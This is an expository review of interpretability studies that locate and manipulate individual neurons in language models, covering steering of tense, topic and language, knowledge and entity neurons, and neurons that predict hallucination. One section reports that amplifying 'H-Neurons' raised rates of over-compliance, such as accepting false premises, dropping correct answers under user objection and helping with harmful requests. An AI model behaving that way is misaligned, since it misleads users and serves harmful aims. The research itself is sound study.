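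Overwriting a single unit changed past tense to present for 67% of 1,225 verbs and present to past for 49% of 3,235. Only 7% and 8% of the verbs, respectively, kept their original tense. For another 25% and 42%, the English verb matched no tensed word in the translation. Bau and colleagues call this a partial success because the old tense is gone, but it could also be damage, and some of these verbs may have had no tensed counterpart before the intervention. At the setting that worked best, the translations lost about 2 BLEU points.

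Number and gender were harder to switch. The best five units changed number in 37% of cases and gender in 21%, and adding more units didn't help. Bau and colleagues suspect that the network spreads these properties over more units. Spanish grammar is probably part of the reason too, because most Spanish nouns have a fixed gender. To make "parties" masculine, the network had to replace "partes" with "partidos", which usually means political parties, so changing the gender also changed the meaning.

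In one translation of "The interested parties", a small increase in one unit at "parties" produced "La parte interesada", where the article, noun and adjective are all singular. The experimenters changed the unit only at the noun, and the rest of the network made the other words agree. A larger increase produced "Gran útil" ("great useful"), which is singular but meaningless.

### Topic in GPT-2

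In *Self-conditioning Pre-Trained Language Models*, Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2021) looked for units that could impose a topic on GPT-2's text. They defined each concept by up to 1,000 sentences that contain it and up to 1,000 that do not. They recorded each unit's highest activation in each sentence, then scored the unit by average precision, which measures how well those activations rank the sentences containing the concept above the others. The k units with the highest scores were the concept's "expert units". During generation, they fixed each expert unit at its average value on the sentences containing the concept.

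That value is an ordinary one for the unit, so the intervention gains strength mainly from the number of units. Suau and colleagues explain the expected result with a product of two probabilities:

p(x | c) ∝ p(c | x) · p(x)

A text x about concept c must contain the concept (the first factor) and read like language (the second). Clamping more units raises the first factor until it overwhelms the second.

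One example used the concept "bird" and the opening "Once upon a time" in the large version of GPT-2, which has 414,720 units in the analysis. With 40 units clamped, the sample was about treasures and a horse. With 60 it mentioned an invasion of house sparrows, and with 80 it described ancestors who rode on "chicken-like air wings". With 200 units, or 0.048% of the total, it ended by repeating the word "bird". The useful range looks narrow, though a single sample per setting gives only a rough threshold. *Finding Experts in Transformer Models* (2020), an earlier account of the method, adds that more units produce more of the concept only if those units have learned it.

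Words with two meanings provide a better test of whether the units merely promote a keyword. Suau and colleagues chose one set of units for "lead" in the sense of an advantage in a race and another for the metal. The first set produced a sentence about someone who starts at the front and another person on a podium. The second produced one about nickel, zinc and copper. Neither sample contains the word "lead", so promoting that one word can't explain them, though promoting a group of related words could.

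The numbers are more reliable for pronouns. GPT-2 tends to follow "The nurse said that" with "she" and "The warrior desired that" with "he". For 1,037 openings about occupations, Suau and colleagues counted how many units they had to clamp before the feminine and masculine pronouns became equally likely. The median was about 15 units for "woman" and 4 for "man". Openings with a stronger initial bias needed more units, with correlations of −0.81 for "woman" and 0.65 for "man". The number of units needed therefore depends on both the property and how strongly the prompt favours the opposite result.

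In two tests, the 30 top-ranked expert units raised the probability of the intended pronoun more than ten random sets of 30 did on average. But the effect did not decline steadily down the ranking. In one test, the units ranked 121 to 150 had a larger effect than some higher-ranked groups, so how well a unit works as a detector is an imperfect guide to how much it influences the output.

At the point of balance, GPT-2 used the words "woman" and "man" about as often as it did without the intervention. FUDGE, a controlled-generation method that reweights the output words directly, reached balance only when the probability of producing the word itself was above 0.9. Suau and colleagues also measured perplexity, the inverse of the typical probability that another language model gives each token, so lower values indicate more natural text. Their method had median values of 69.5 for "woman" and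 64.6 for "man", compared with 85.4 and 83.3 for FUDGE. These figures compare the two methods but don't measure how much fluency GPT-2 lost.

Setting expert units to zero did not remove a concept from the text. Suau and colleagues conclude that the units can induce a concept but not remove it, so they seem sufficient but not necessary. The failure could also have occurred because other components took over the units' role, or because zero was an arbitrary replacement value.

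### Sentiment, ten tokens at a time

Units can also be chosen by the words that their write directions promote. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) built *LM-Debugger*, an interactive tool for this kind of search. They looked in GPT-2 for neurons that promote words such as "terrible, mediocre, boring" or "spacious, superb, delicious", and added others with similar write directions. They then switched on five or six neurons for each sentiment by setting each one's activation to the largest in its layer.

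Geva and colleagues printed continuations of at most ten tokens for four openings from restaurant reviews. With the positive neurons on, the model continued "Place was" with "good, good food, good staff, good people". With the negative neurons on, it continued "Service in this place is" with "a waste of a bunch of crap that is too". They count every example as a success, though one of the negative continuations only describes the place as "too far for us to get lost".

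Ten tokens are too few for a verdict with reasons, and the search selected neurons because they promote evaluative words, so the examples show only that the tool can control words.

### Thousands of units for a language

Language is easier to score because software can identify the language of a whole text. In *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models* (2024), Kojima, Okimura and colleagues adapted the expert-unit method to six languages, with 500 texts in each. They averaged a unit's activation over the text instead of taking its peak, because every word shows which language the text is in. Besides the 1,000 units with the highest average precision for the target language, they also selected the 1,000 with the lowest. During generation they clamped each of the 2,000 to its median value on texts in that language.

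Each model generated 100 texts from only a start marker. The table gives the percentage of texts in the target language before and after the intervention.

| Target language | XGLM (564 million parameters) | BLOOM (1.7 billion) | Llama 2 (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 40 → 89 | 37 → 88 | 83 → 89 |
| German | 0 → 95 | 0 → 86 | 0 → 23 |
| French | 0 → 90 | 13 → 98 | 2 → 7 |
| Spanish | 2 → 78 | 18 → 97 | 1 → 35 |
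| Chinese | 7 → 79 | 6 → 90 | 0 → 50 |
| Japanese | 7 → 99 | 0 → 97 | 1 → 10 |

In BLOOM, clamping only the low-scoring units for Chinese raised the share of generated texts in Chinese to 89%, while clamping only the high-scoring units left it at 1%. A search limited to units that become active on Chinese would have missed the units that caused this increase.

Llama 2 responded much less than the other models. This could be because the same 2,000 units make up only 0.15% of its units, compared with 0.9% of XGLM's, or because about 90% of its training text was English.

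Some of the successes are shallow. The printed XGLM sample for Spanish is a repetitive list of South American countries. Kojima and colleagues therefore also tested translation, with a prompt that asked for "a target language" without naming one. Clamping the German units in XGLM raised the share of German output from 0% to 38% on one dataset, but the BLEU score stayed at zero. The model tended to write the word "Deutsch". In Llama 2, the share of German rose from 0% to 66% and BLEU from 2.6 to 17.7, so the model was translating. Llama 2 probably responded better here because the prompt already called for another language, and the units only had to determine which one.

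The units had much less effect when the prompt specified the language. With a request for German, clamping the Spanish, French, Japanese or Chinese units in Llama 2 produced the corresponding language at most 3% of the time. The Chinese units were an exception with a request for Japanese, producing Chinese in 96% of cases. Kojima and colleagues point to an unusually large overlap between the Japanese and Chinese units in this model.

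The same experiment isolates the side effects of clamping, because clamping the German units is unnecessary when the prompt already asks for German. Doing so still reduced BLEU from 32.8 to 24.4. In the corresponding test, clamping the Japanese units lowered BLEU by 4.6 points. Clamping presumably deleted information that those units carried from word to word.

When Kojima and colleagues varied the number of units for Spanish in XGLM, the share of Spanish text generally rose until somewhere between 1,000 and 10,000 units. Beyond that, the quality fell and the sentences eventually broke down. They found the same pattern in the other models and languages. Their default of 2,000 units was not a minimum, and a later experiment switched a model's output from English to Chinese with a single neuron.

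### Selecting units by their effect

The older methods mostly rank units one at a time, by what each unit detects or which words it promotes. Two methods from 2026 instead search for a group of units that together produce the desired output.

Yu and colleagues also look for small sets of units that are sufficient to preserve the next token. They start with the units that contribute most to that token, add a unit only if fixing it makes the token more stable, and stop once the set meets their threshold for sufficiency. They then try removing each unit from the set in turn. For factual sentences, such as those ending in a place name, the sets averaged 2.82 units and preserved the token in 92.6% of cases, compared with 50.3% for the ten largest contributors.

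Yu and colleagues also searched for units that would keep the output in Chinese, using four short Chinese prompts. Fixing these units while Gemma 2, a small open model from Google, completed English sentences produced Chinese 89.4% of the time. Asking for Chinese through examples in the prompt produced it 60.4% of the time, and fixing the five largest contributors produced it 14.8% of the time. They do not state how many units they fixed to reach 89.4%.

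The quality of the Chinese is difficult to judge. Its perplexity was 251, far below the 1,162 for the prompted version, but there is no figure for the unmodified model. The similarity in meaning between the English input and the Chinese output was 0.29, where 1 is the closest match. Yu and colleagues take this as evidence that meaning survived, because the two alternatives scored lower. But a continuation need not mean the same as the sentence it continues, so the score is inconclusive.

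In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) use "neurons" to mean the numbers that attention heads produce before these enter the residual stream, not MLP neurons. For each unit, they compute a′, the difference between its average activation with ten worked examples of a task in the prompt and with none. They multiply a′ by g, an estimate of how much the correct answer's logit changes per unit of activation, and keep the n units with the largest products.

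This first choice treats the units as independent, but they interact. If the network multiplies two activations a and b, shifting them by δ and ε changes the product by aε + bδ + δε, and testing each unit alone misses the δε term. Ernst and colleagues therefore adjust which units are in the set and the strength of each over up to 50 steps, recalculating the effects as they go.

On 12 tasks with short answers, such as naming a country's capital, 64 units were enough for average accuracies between 86% and 98% in three models, without any worked examples in the prompt. Many tasks needed only 4 to 32 units. In Qwen3-8B, the adjustment raised accuracy with 64 units from 53% to 87% on the tasks whose answers do not appear in the prompt. The adjusted version did not consistently make a larger total change, so the gain probably came from choosing and balancing the units better. With fewer than 64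 units, spreading them over several layers also worked much better than taking them all from one.

These tasks test only the first token of an answer. To test open-ended text, Ernst and colleagues used AxBench, a benchmark in which a model must follow an ordinary instruction while an intervention adds a described concept. The concepts come from sparse autoencoder features, which are learned alternatives to neurons. GPT-4o-mini gives each response three scores from 0 to 2, for the presence of the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, and it is zero if any of them is zero. A response with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5.

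With 1,024 units per concept, the method matched recent techniques that change the whole residual stream. Smaller sets performed worse, though 64 units still matched some older techniques. GPT-4o-mini also wrote the texts from which the method learned each concept, so the scores may partly reflect a resemblance to its own style. The concepts range from subject matter, such as personal loss and health struggles, to surface features, such as occurrences of the word "on". Both of these examples scored 0.80.

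The selected units were only partly specific to their concepts. In the larger of two Gemma 2 models, Ernst and colleagues examined sets of 256 units for 150 concepts that worked well. 81 of the units each appeared in more than 80% of the sets, so these shared units made up at least a quarter of a set on average. They may help express almost any added concept. The other units carried more specific information, since concepts with related meanings tended to have overlapping sets.

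### Number of units and strength of control

The number of units changed means little without knowing how far each one was pushed, because small pushes from many MLP neurons can add up to the same vector as one large push. If k neurons each contribute a push of length L in the same direction, the total has length kL. If their directions are at right angles, the total is only L√k. A hundred neurons with pushes of length 0.1 therefore produce a total of 10 in the first case and 1 in the second. Suau and colleagues kept every unit at a typical value and needed dozens of units for a topic, while Yu and colleagues needed fewer than three for a token but set those units far above their recorded range.

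The number of units needed does not rise steadily from grammar to topic. One recurrent unit could switch tense, but five could seldom switch gender. Dozens of units could introduce birds into a story, while the standard setting for controlling language was 2,000. The number depends on how the experimenters chose the units, how strongly the prompt favored different output and what counted as success. The figures in the last column of the table below come from different tests, so they are not comparable between rows.

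| Property | Study | Model | Units changed | Success | Measured damage to fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb tense | Bau and colleagues | English–Spanish recurrent network | 1 | 67% past to present, 49% present to past | About 2 BLEU points lost |
| Grammatical number; gender | Bau and colleagues | Same network | 5 | 37%; 21% | BLEU generally fell |
| Pronoun balance | Suau and colleagues | GPT-2 medium | Median of 15 for "woman", 4 for "man" | Equal odds, by definition | Perplexity 69.5 and 64.6, with no unmodified figure |
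| Topic (birds) | Suau and colleagues | GPT-2 large | 60 to 80 | One printed sample per setting | Repetition at 200 units |
| Sentiment | Geva and colleagues | GPT-2 | 5 or 6 | Four printed openings | Printed samples only |
| Language | Kojima and colleagues | XGLM | 2,000 | Average rose from 9.3% to 88.3% | Collapse with too many units |
| Language | Kojima and colleagues | Llama 2 | 2,000 | Average rose from 14.5% to 35.7% | BLEU fell from 32.8 to 24.4 when the prompt already asked for German |
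| Chinese output | Yu and colleagues | Gemma 2 | Not stated | 89.4% | Perplexity 251, with no unmodified figure |
| Task with a short answer | Ernst and colleagues | Qwen 3, Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 | 64 | Averages of 86% to 98% | Not applicable to a single token |
| Described concept | Ernst and colleagues | Gemma 2 | 1,024 | Similar to changing the whole residual stream | Included in the combined score |

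## Neurons tied to facts and to steps of reasoning

A language or topic can show in almost any sentence, so a neuron may be able to produce it just by making certain words more likely. To control a fact, a neuron would have to change the answers to differently worded and related questions together. For example, someone who learns that a country has moved its capital will report the change in any wording, and will also answer differently when asked where the government sits. Several groups have reported neurons tied to a single fact, a particular person or place, or one step in a chain of reasoning, but nearly all of them judged success by the first word of an answer.

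### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the neurons that supply a fact to BERT, a transformer that fills in blanks instead of continuing a text. They wrote each fact as a sentence with one word missing, such as "The capital of Ireland is __", and scored the model's 36,864 MLP neurons by their contribution to the right word. Let ā be a neuron's normal activation, and let P(a) be the probability of the right word when the neuron is set to a. The score is

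Attr = ā ∫₀¹ P′(αā) dα

where P′ is the rate at which the probability changes with the activation. In practice, Dai and colleagues replaced the integral with a sum over 20 steps between zero and the normal value. If only one neuron moves, the integral equals P(ā) − P(0), the probability that the right word would lose if somebody zeroed that neuron alone.

A neuron can also score highly because it helps with the grammar of one particular sentence. To exclude such neurons, Dai and colleagues used about nine phrasings of each fact and kept the neurons that scored highly in most of them. They adjusted the required share of phrasings until each relation, such as "capital of", had between two and five neurons per fact on average. The final figure of 4.13 neurons per fact therefore partly reflects this choice and can't show how concentrated facts are in BERT. The overlap between facts is more informative.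 Two facts about the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for facts about different relations.

Zeroing a fact's neurons lowered the probability of the right word by 29% of its value on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Zeroing and doubling neurons chosen only for high activation lowered it by 1.5% and 1.3%, respectively. The drop from zeroing a fact's neurons is largely expected, because they were selected using a score that already measures the effect of zeroing. Doubling is a better test because the score does not depend on activations above the normal value. Neither effect is large enough to suggest that the neurons determine the answer. After zeroing, a word with a probability of 0.60 would fall to about 0.43 and could easily remain the model's first choice.

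The neurons also seem to respond to sentences that state the fact. Their average activation was 0.485 in web sentences that mentioned both a fact's subject and its answer, with the answer blanked out, and 0.019 in sentences that mentioned only the subject. The neurons for Ireland's capital were most active on sentences calling Dublin "the capital and largest city" and nearly inactive on one about enjoying a visit there. But only the first kind of sentence contains the word "capital", so it's unclear from these examples whether the neurons respond to the fact or to its usual wording.

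Dai and colleagues also tried to change facts permanently by editing the write directions of about four neurons per fact. They subtracted the word vector of the old answer and added eight times the word vector of a new one. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons. This edit makes a neuron promote the new answer whenever the neuron is active, so the edit's success is weak evidence that the neuron stored the original fact.

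Their erasure experiment is better evidence of specificity. For each relation, they set to zero the write directions of the 20 neurons that appeared most often. Erasing the neurons for where people worked raised BERT's perplexity on the missing words from 58 to 140, and raised it by about 10% on other relations. Erasing those for place of birth doubled the perplexity with almost no effect on other relations, but the starting perplexity was 1,450, so BERT already predicted those facts poorly.

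### Knowledge or patterns of word use

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, argue that MLP neurons store "token expression patterns", or regularities in which words appear together, rather than knowledge. They applied the search used for facts to grammar. In BERT, they traced the choice between "this" or "that" and "these" or "those" to two neurons, one for the singular and one for the plural. Grammar was about as localized as facts, and its neurons were in the same upper layers.

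This similarity alone isn't evidence against knowledge neurons. A method that scores neurons by their effect on one word will find high-scoring neurons for any word the model predicts well, whatever the reason for the prediction.

Zeroing the plural neuron gives stronger support to Niu and colleagues. It lowered the probability of "these" and "those", and also of plural words that weren't used in the search, such as "both" and "several", so the neuron does more than promote two words. But it also lowered the probability of "scattered", which can go with a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", though it appears more often with plural ones. The neuron's influence follows how often words occur together, even where no grammatical rule applies.

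The neurons also had little influence on the final choice. Zeroing them reversed the model's preference for the grammatical form in at most 5.2% of sentence pairs. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite another group's tests, in which the knowledge-neuron method produced the intended new answer in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neurons contain relevant information while the rest of the network determines the output, though other components may also compensate for changes to the neurons and hide part of their effect.

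In two further tests, editing a fact did not change statements that follow from it. After one edit, a large version of GPT-2 completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but still continued "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". The first failure is ambiguous, because a model could store the two directions of a fact separately. The second is hard to explain unless the edit changed an association between particular words.

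However, Niu and colleagues made these edits with ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which rewrites the weight matrix of an MLP block. The results count against the broader claim that editing an MLP block edits knowledge, but they don't test the small sets of neurons that Dai and colleagues identified. The evidence that those neurons track word use is the effect on "scattered" and the low rate of reversed choices.

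It is also uncertain whether attribution finds fact-specific neurons in other models. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) applied it to the last layer of the smallest GPT-2 with 20 factual prompts. Eight neurons each ranked among the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts, though the answers were as different as "Paris" and "Jupiter". Zeroing the top 20 raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points on average. Balogh concludes that these neurons adjust the output in general ways, such as promoting common function words, while attention heads supply the fact.

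The rise is surprising because zeroing a neuron with a positive score should lower the probability of the right answer if no other neuron changes. The neurons may interact, or the ranking may have included neurons with large negative scores. A result from one layer of GPT-2 doesn't show that the same happens in BERT, where neurons for different relations hardly overlapped.

### Neurons for people and places

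A neuron could help a model recall many facts without storing any of them, by signaling to later layers which person or thing a question is about. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026) calls such neurons "entity cells", after the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that responds to one particular person.

To find them, they gave the model phrases such as "The role of Donald Trump" and "The origin of Donald Trump" and recorded every MLP neuron's activation at the last token of the name. They converted each activation to a value z, its distance from the neuron's average over 399 unrelated prompts, measured in standard deviations. The score for a neuron is

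S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

with both statistics taken over the phrases about one entity. The score is high if the name moves the neuron far from its usual value and does so whatever else the phrase asks about. It takes no account of the model's answers. Any effect on those answers is therefore a real finding, whereas the knowledge-neuron method partly guarantees such an effect.

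Yona and colleagues selected the top neuron for each of 200 well-known entities, including 48 people and 82 places. In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of these neurons were in the first six of the model's 28 layers.

They then multiplied each neuron's activation by a factor lowered from 1 to −3. For Barack Obama's neuron, a measure of how well the model recalled facts about him fell from 1 to 0.12, while the same measure for Donald Trump was still 0.996. The model could still continue the prompt fluently. For 131 of the 200 neurons, the intervention substantially reduced recall of facts about the neuron's own entity without destabilising the model.

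Yona and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the neurons are necessary, but a factor of −3 makes each neuron write the opposite of its usual vector at three times the usual strength, which could cancel information that other neurons supply. A factor of zero would be a fairer test of necessity because it would only remove the neuron's contribution.

To test sufficiency, they replaced the name in a question with the letter X, as in "Who is the spouse of X?". They gave X an internal vector averaged over many entities and then changed one neuron:

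a ← m + α(v − m)

Here m is the neuron's value in the average vector, v is its value when the entity's name is present, and α sets the strength. A trial succeeded if the first token of a correct answer was among the model's five most probable next tokens. With the name present, the model succeeded on 109 of 262 questions about the 131 entities. On those 109, activating the entity's neuron succeeded 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% for the average vector alone and 1.8% for activating another entity's neuron.

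This is strong evidence that a single neuron can determine which person a model's answer is about. The neuron writes the same vector whether the question concerns a spouse or a birthplace, so it can't supply the answer directly, and later layers must retrieve the fact. But Yona and colleagues tried nine strengths for each entity and reported the best, with α as high as 200. At α = 200, the neuron is 200 times as far from its average value as the entity's real name would put it. They also used at most two questions per entity, too few to show that one neuron gives access to all the facts the model stores about someone.

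The neurons respond to more than one spelling. The search found one neuron for most variants of Obama's name and another for "Paris" in several scripts. But the city of Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid share a neuron, as do Japan and the Empire of Japan. Because the search examined activations at the last token of each name, it may have found neurons for the words "Madrid" and "Japan" rather than for the specific entities. If a neuron is equally active for a city and a football club, its activation doesn't indicate which one a question is about.

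The results were much weaker outside the Qwen family. In the table below, activation counts as successful if it restored the answer's probability to at least 30% of its value with the name present and clearly beat both controls. Up to five neurons could be activated per entity, though in Qwen2.5 a single neuron was enough in all but one successful case.

| Model | Entities that passed the suppression test, of 200 | Of these, entities that also passed the activation test |
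|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

These models are of similar size, so not every large language model develops a neuron of this kind. The others may represent each entity across many neurons, which a search for a single stable neuron would miss. Even in OLMo, which has the next-best results, suppressing an entity's neuron also disturbed recall about the control entity.

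### The "say a capital" neuron

Some questions depend on a fact that neither the question nor the answer mentions. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model can first work out that the state is Texas and then that its capital is Austin. It could also have learned to associate Dallas directly with Austin. Arora and colleagues used 50 questions of this form to investigate which of these happens in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

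Arora and colleagues scored each neuron by multiplying its activation by a gradient. They computed the gradient in a simplified version of the model, with the nonlinear operations replaced by linear approximations for the given prompt. On the Dallas question, 257 neurons contributed substantially to the most probable answers. They picked 23 of these that had meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them by hand into six groups, such as "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of a different state, which suggests that the model represents Texas as an intermediate step in reaching the answer "Austin".

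The most influential neuron in the "say a capital" group is number 8079 in layer 23. Its automatically generated description is the word "is" in sentences about state capitals. Arora and colleagues multiplied its activation on all 50 questions by factors from 0 (off) to 2 (double), in steps of 0.25, which kept it much closer to normal than in the entity experiments. At each setting, they measured the probability of the capital, the state and the city named in the question. In most of the examples, they could change the most probable answer from the capital to the state. Lowering the activation presumably causes this change, since the neuron normally contributes to naming the capital.

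The new answer was usually the state, which the question doesn't name, whereas general damage to the network could produce any wrong answer. The model must therefore have had the state available, as it would if it had found the state first and then failed to move on to the capital. The result also held across many states. The neuron's write direction is fixed, so it can promote "Austin" in one question and "Sacramento" in another only if later layers combine its output with information about the state, or if its vector promotes the names of capitals as a group.

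Arora and colleagues take the result as evidence that the model maps states to their capitals internally. Another explanation is that the model has already found both Texas and Austin by this layer, and the neuron only makes it favor the kind of name the question asks for, without helping to find the capital. One could test this by asking which state contains Dallas and setting the neuron to the value it has on questions about capitals. If the model then answered "Austin", the neuron would be sufficient to redirect a question that never mentioned a capital. Distinguishing the two explanations would also require checking whether "Austin" was already recoverable from the residual stream below layer 23.

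### Would other neurons have done as well?

More than one neuron may be able to change a given answer. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) reports separate sets of neurons for the same fact. Suppressing one set barely lowered the probability of the answer, but suppressing neurons from both sets lowered it significantly. *Cracking Factual Knowledge* (2024) also describes subsets of neurons that can each express the same fact independently. A method that scores one neuron at a time could miss such neurons.

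Yavuz examined the same problem for steps of reasoning. He started from a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire that used a riddle about *The Lion King*. Removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer from "Scar" to "Simba". With 18 random neurons removed instead, the model still gave "Scar" a probability of 0.91. This shows that the group matters, but not whether the model needed all 18 neurons or whether removing a different group would have had the same effect.

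In his own two-step questions, the first step was, for example, to name a film's main character. When he copied in the activations of 12 chosen neurons from the first step, that step's answer became more probable than the correct one in 28 of 32 cases across three small models. Copying in the activations of 12 random neurons never had this effect. He then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. The smallest subset that changed the preference had between one and eight neurons, and in 8 of the 28 cases it was a single neuron.

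Non-overlapping subsets that each worked were more common when the model was less sure of its answer. They existed in 13 of 15 cases where the correct answer led by less than 4 logits, but in only 4 of 13 where it led by more. This pattern is plausible because many small changes can reverse a close decision, but it needs confirmation because Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after seeing some of the results. The search also covered only subsets of the 12 chosen neurons, so when it found no alternative, one could still have existed elsewhere in the model.

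The subsets of neurons with the largest effects on one wording of a question also had the largest effects on its other wordings, with rank correlations of 0.97 or 0.98. The same neurons had much less influence on different questions. A group typically removed 1.5 to 1.9 times the correct answer's lead on its own question, which is enough to reverse the preference, but only 0.09 to 0.18 times on other questions, even with activations taken from the matching first step.

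The "say a capital" neuron carries over to many more questions, probably because all 50 require the same final step, whereas Yavuz's questions range from film characters to oceans. But a neuron that transfers widely doesn't always carry meaningful content. Yavuz's neurons for capital cities also affected every question, yet their signal was nearly constant. The "say a capital" neuron's signal may be nearly constant too, which would fit its supposed role. If so, replacing its activation with the value from another question about a capital should not change the answer, but using the value from a question about a state should.

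When Yavuz copied activations from an unrelated two-step question into his groups of neurons, the correct answer still lost most of its lead, typically 85% to 92%. Part of the effect therefore comes from disrupting the correct answer, regardless of what is copied in, so the groups don't carry only the first step's answer either.

### When the answer runs past one word

Yavuz also printed short answers from Qwen3-1.7B. In seven of the eleven cases, the intervention made the model give only the first step's answer, such as "Simba" or "Portugal". When he asked for the country containing the city where the Beatles formed, the model replied "Liverpool, England" instead of "England". The intervention succeeded if judged by the first word, but the full answer contains the right country, so the model still completed both steps. When he asked about the birthplace of the *Mona Lisa*'s painter, the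 altered answer began with Leonardo da Vinci's name and then turned to his birthplace, so it too may have ended with the right country.

Yavuz intervened only at the last token of the prompt, so the model computed the rest of the answer almost normally, with access to the original question. It could return to the right answer or elaborate on the false first word. A test that stops at the first token can't distinguish these outcomes. Yona and colleagues warn that scores from such tests may reflect a primed word and can also miss knowledge that takes several tokens to express.

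If the "say a capital" neuron is active mainly where the text is about to name a capital, turning it down at every token of a travel guide would still leave most sentences unchanged. The model might write that the capital is Texas and still go on to describe the parks and music venues of Austin.

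## Neurons that detect hallucination but may not govern it

When a language model lacks the information to answer a question, it often generates a fluent but false answer, called a hallucination. Several groups have found neurons whose activations predict these errors. If the neurons also caused the errors, reducing those activations would make the model more accurate. So far, researchers have found it much easier to predict the errors than to change how often they occur.

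### How researchers find the neurons

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, had language models answer trivia questions ten times each. They kept 1,000 questions with ten correct answers and 1,000 with ten wrong ones. They then measured how much each MLP neuron contributed to its block's output while the model was producing the answer itself, using the CETT score:

CETT_i = |a_i| · ‖v_i‖ / ‖Σ_j a_j v_j‖

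This score is the length of the vector that neuron i adds, divided by the length of the whole block's output. It doesn't depend on the vector's direction, so two neurons that push the output in opposite directions can have the same score.

Gao and colleagues trained a logistic regression classifier on these scores with an L1 penalty, the same method that had singled out the sentiment neuron. They called the neurons with positive weights, which contribute more to wrong answers, "H-Neurons". In six models, the classifiers used at most 0.035% of the neurons. They classified 70% to 84% of new trivia answers correctly, compared with 56% to 68% for classifiers using the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

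Most later studies report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, instead of accuracy. It is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With n₁ wrong answers, n₀ right ones and R₁ as the sum of the wrong answers' ranks when all scores are sorted from lowest to highest,

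AUROC = (R₁ − n₁(n₁ + 1)/2) / (n₁ n₀)

Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 on three wrong answers and 0.6 and 0.2 on two right ones. Counting from the lowest activation, the wrong answers have ranks 5, 4 and 2, so the AUROC is (11 − 6)/6 ≈ 0.83.

The neuron's AUROC depends only on the order of its activations. Dividing its output weights by a thousand would leave the AUROC unchanged, but the neuron would then have almost no effect on the output.

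The choice of neurons is also somewhat arbitrary. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) repeated a version of the search on resampled data. On average, any two of the resulting sets shared between 45% and 69% of their combined neurons. In Gemma 3 4B, 19 of the 22 selected neurons correlated strongly with neurons outside the set. An L1 penalty tends to keep one neuron from a correlated group and drop the rest. Any neuron in the group can be used for detection, but suppressing one leaves the others active.

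How well detectors work also depends on the subject matter. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained detectors in five models on six kinds of question, from trivia to law and code. The average AUROC was 0.783 on the kind of question each detector was trained on and 0.563 on the others.

### Scaling the H-Neurons

Gao and colleagues multiplied the H-Neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3 and measured how often a model accepted a false premise, adopted false information from the prompt, abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, or helped with a harmful request. These rates generally rose with the factor, though not steadily in every model. The average slope was about 3.0 for the smaller models and 2.4 for the larger ones. If the units are percentage points per unit of the factor, raising the factor from 0 to 3 increased the rates by about seven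 to nine points on average.

Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons promote "over-compliance", a tendency to go along with the user, rather than factual error itself. But they do not describe a control that scaled a matched set of random neurons. They also chose the strength of the L1 penalty partly by how well the model answered trivia questions with the selected neurons suppressed, so they did not select the neurons for detection alone. They say that simply suppressing or amplifying the neurons is not enough for effective control.

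Cavus and colleagues tested whether zeroing selected neurons affects factual accuracy more than zeroing random ones. Zeroing nine selected neurons in Gemma 3 4B lowered its accuracy on trivia questions from 49.6% to 47.2%. Zeroing random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, and doubling the selected ones lowered it to 49.0%. The first drop is statistically significant, and they take it as confirmation that the neurons have a causal effect. But removing neurons that cause hallucination should make a model more accurate.

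The scoring may explain part of the drop, because Cavus and colleagues counted refusals as wrong answers. If the neurons promote a willingness to answer, as Gao and colleagues believe, suppressing them could turn some correct answers into refusals. Suppressing them could also have damaged the model more generally, since Cavus and colleagues did not check its other abilities.

### Medical questions

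In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct comparison of detection and control. They tested three medical models and the general-purpose Llama 3.1 8B on four datasets. MedMCQA and MedQA-USMLE contain medical exam questions. The other two are sets of biomedical research questions from PubMedQA, one labelled by experts and one generated automatically. Each model gave about 21,000 usable answers, of which 21% to 57% were wrong.

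For each layer, Vankadaru and colleagues trained a logistic regression probe on the MLP activations around the start of the answer. The table gives the results for each model's best layer. The last column, calculated from the published counts of right and wrong answers, gives the AUROC of a detector that scores each answer only by the error rate of the dataset its question comes from.

| Model | Best layer | Selected neurons | 500 random neurons | Dataset alone |
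|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 17 | 0.808 | 0.807 | 0.72 |
| Meditron-7B | 14 | 0.796 | 0.789 | 0.77 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 10 | 0.767 | 0.763 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15 | 0.863 | 0.859 | 0.67 |

Selected neurons detected errors better than random ones only in small sets, usually fewer than about 50 neurons. With about 300, the difference had vanished. Vankadaru and colleagues conclude that many neurons carry overlapping versions of the same signal, much as random sets of units in the 2017 network carried sentiment.

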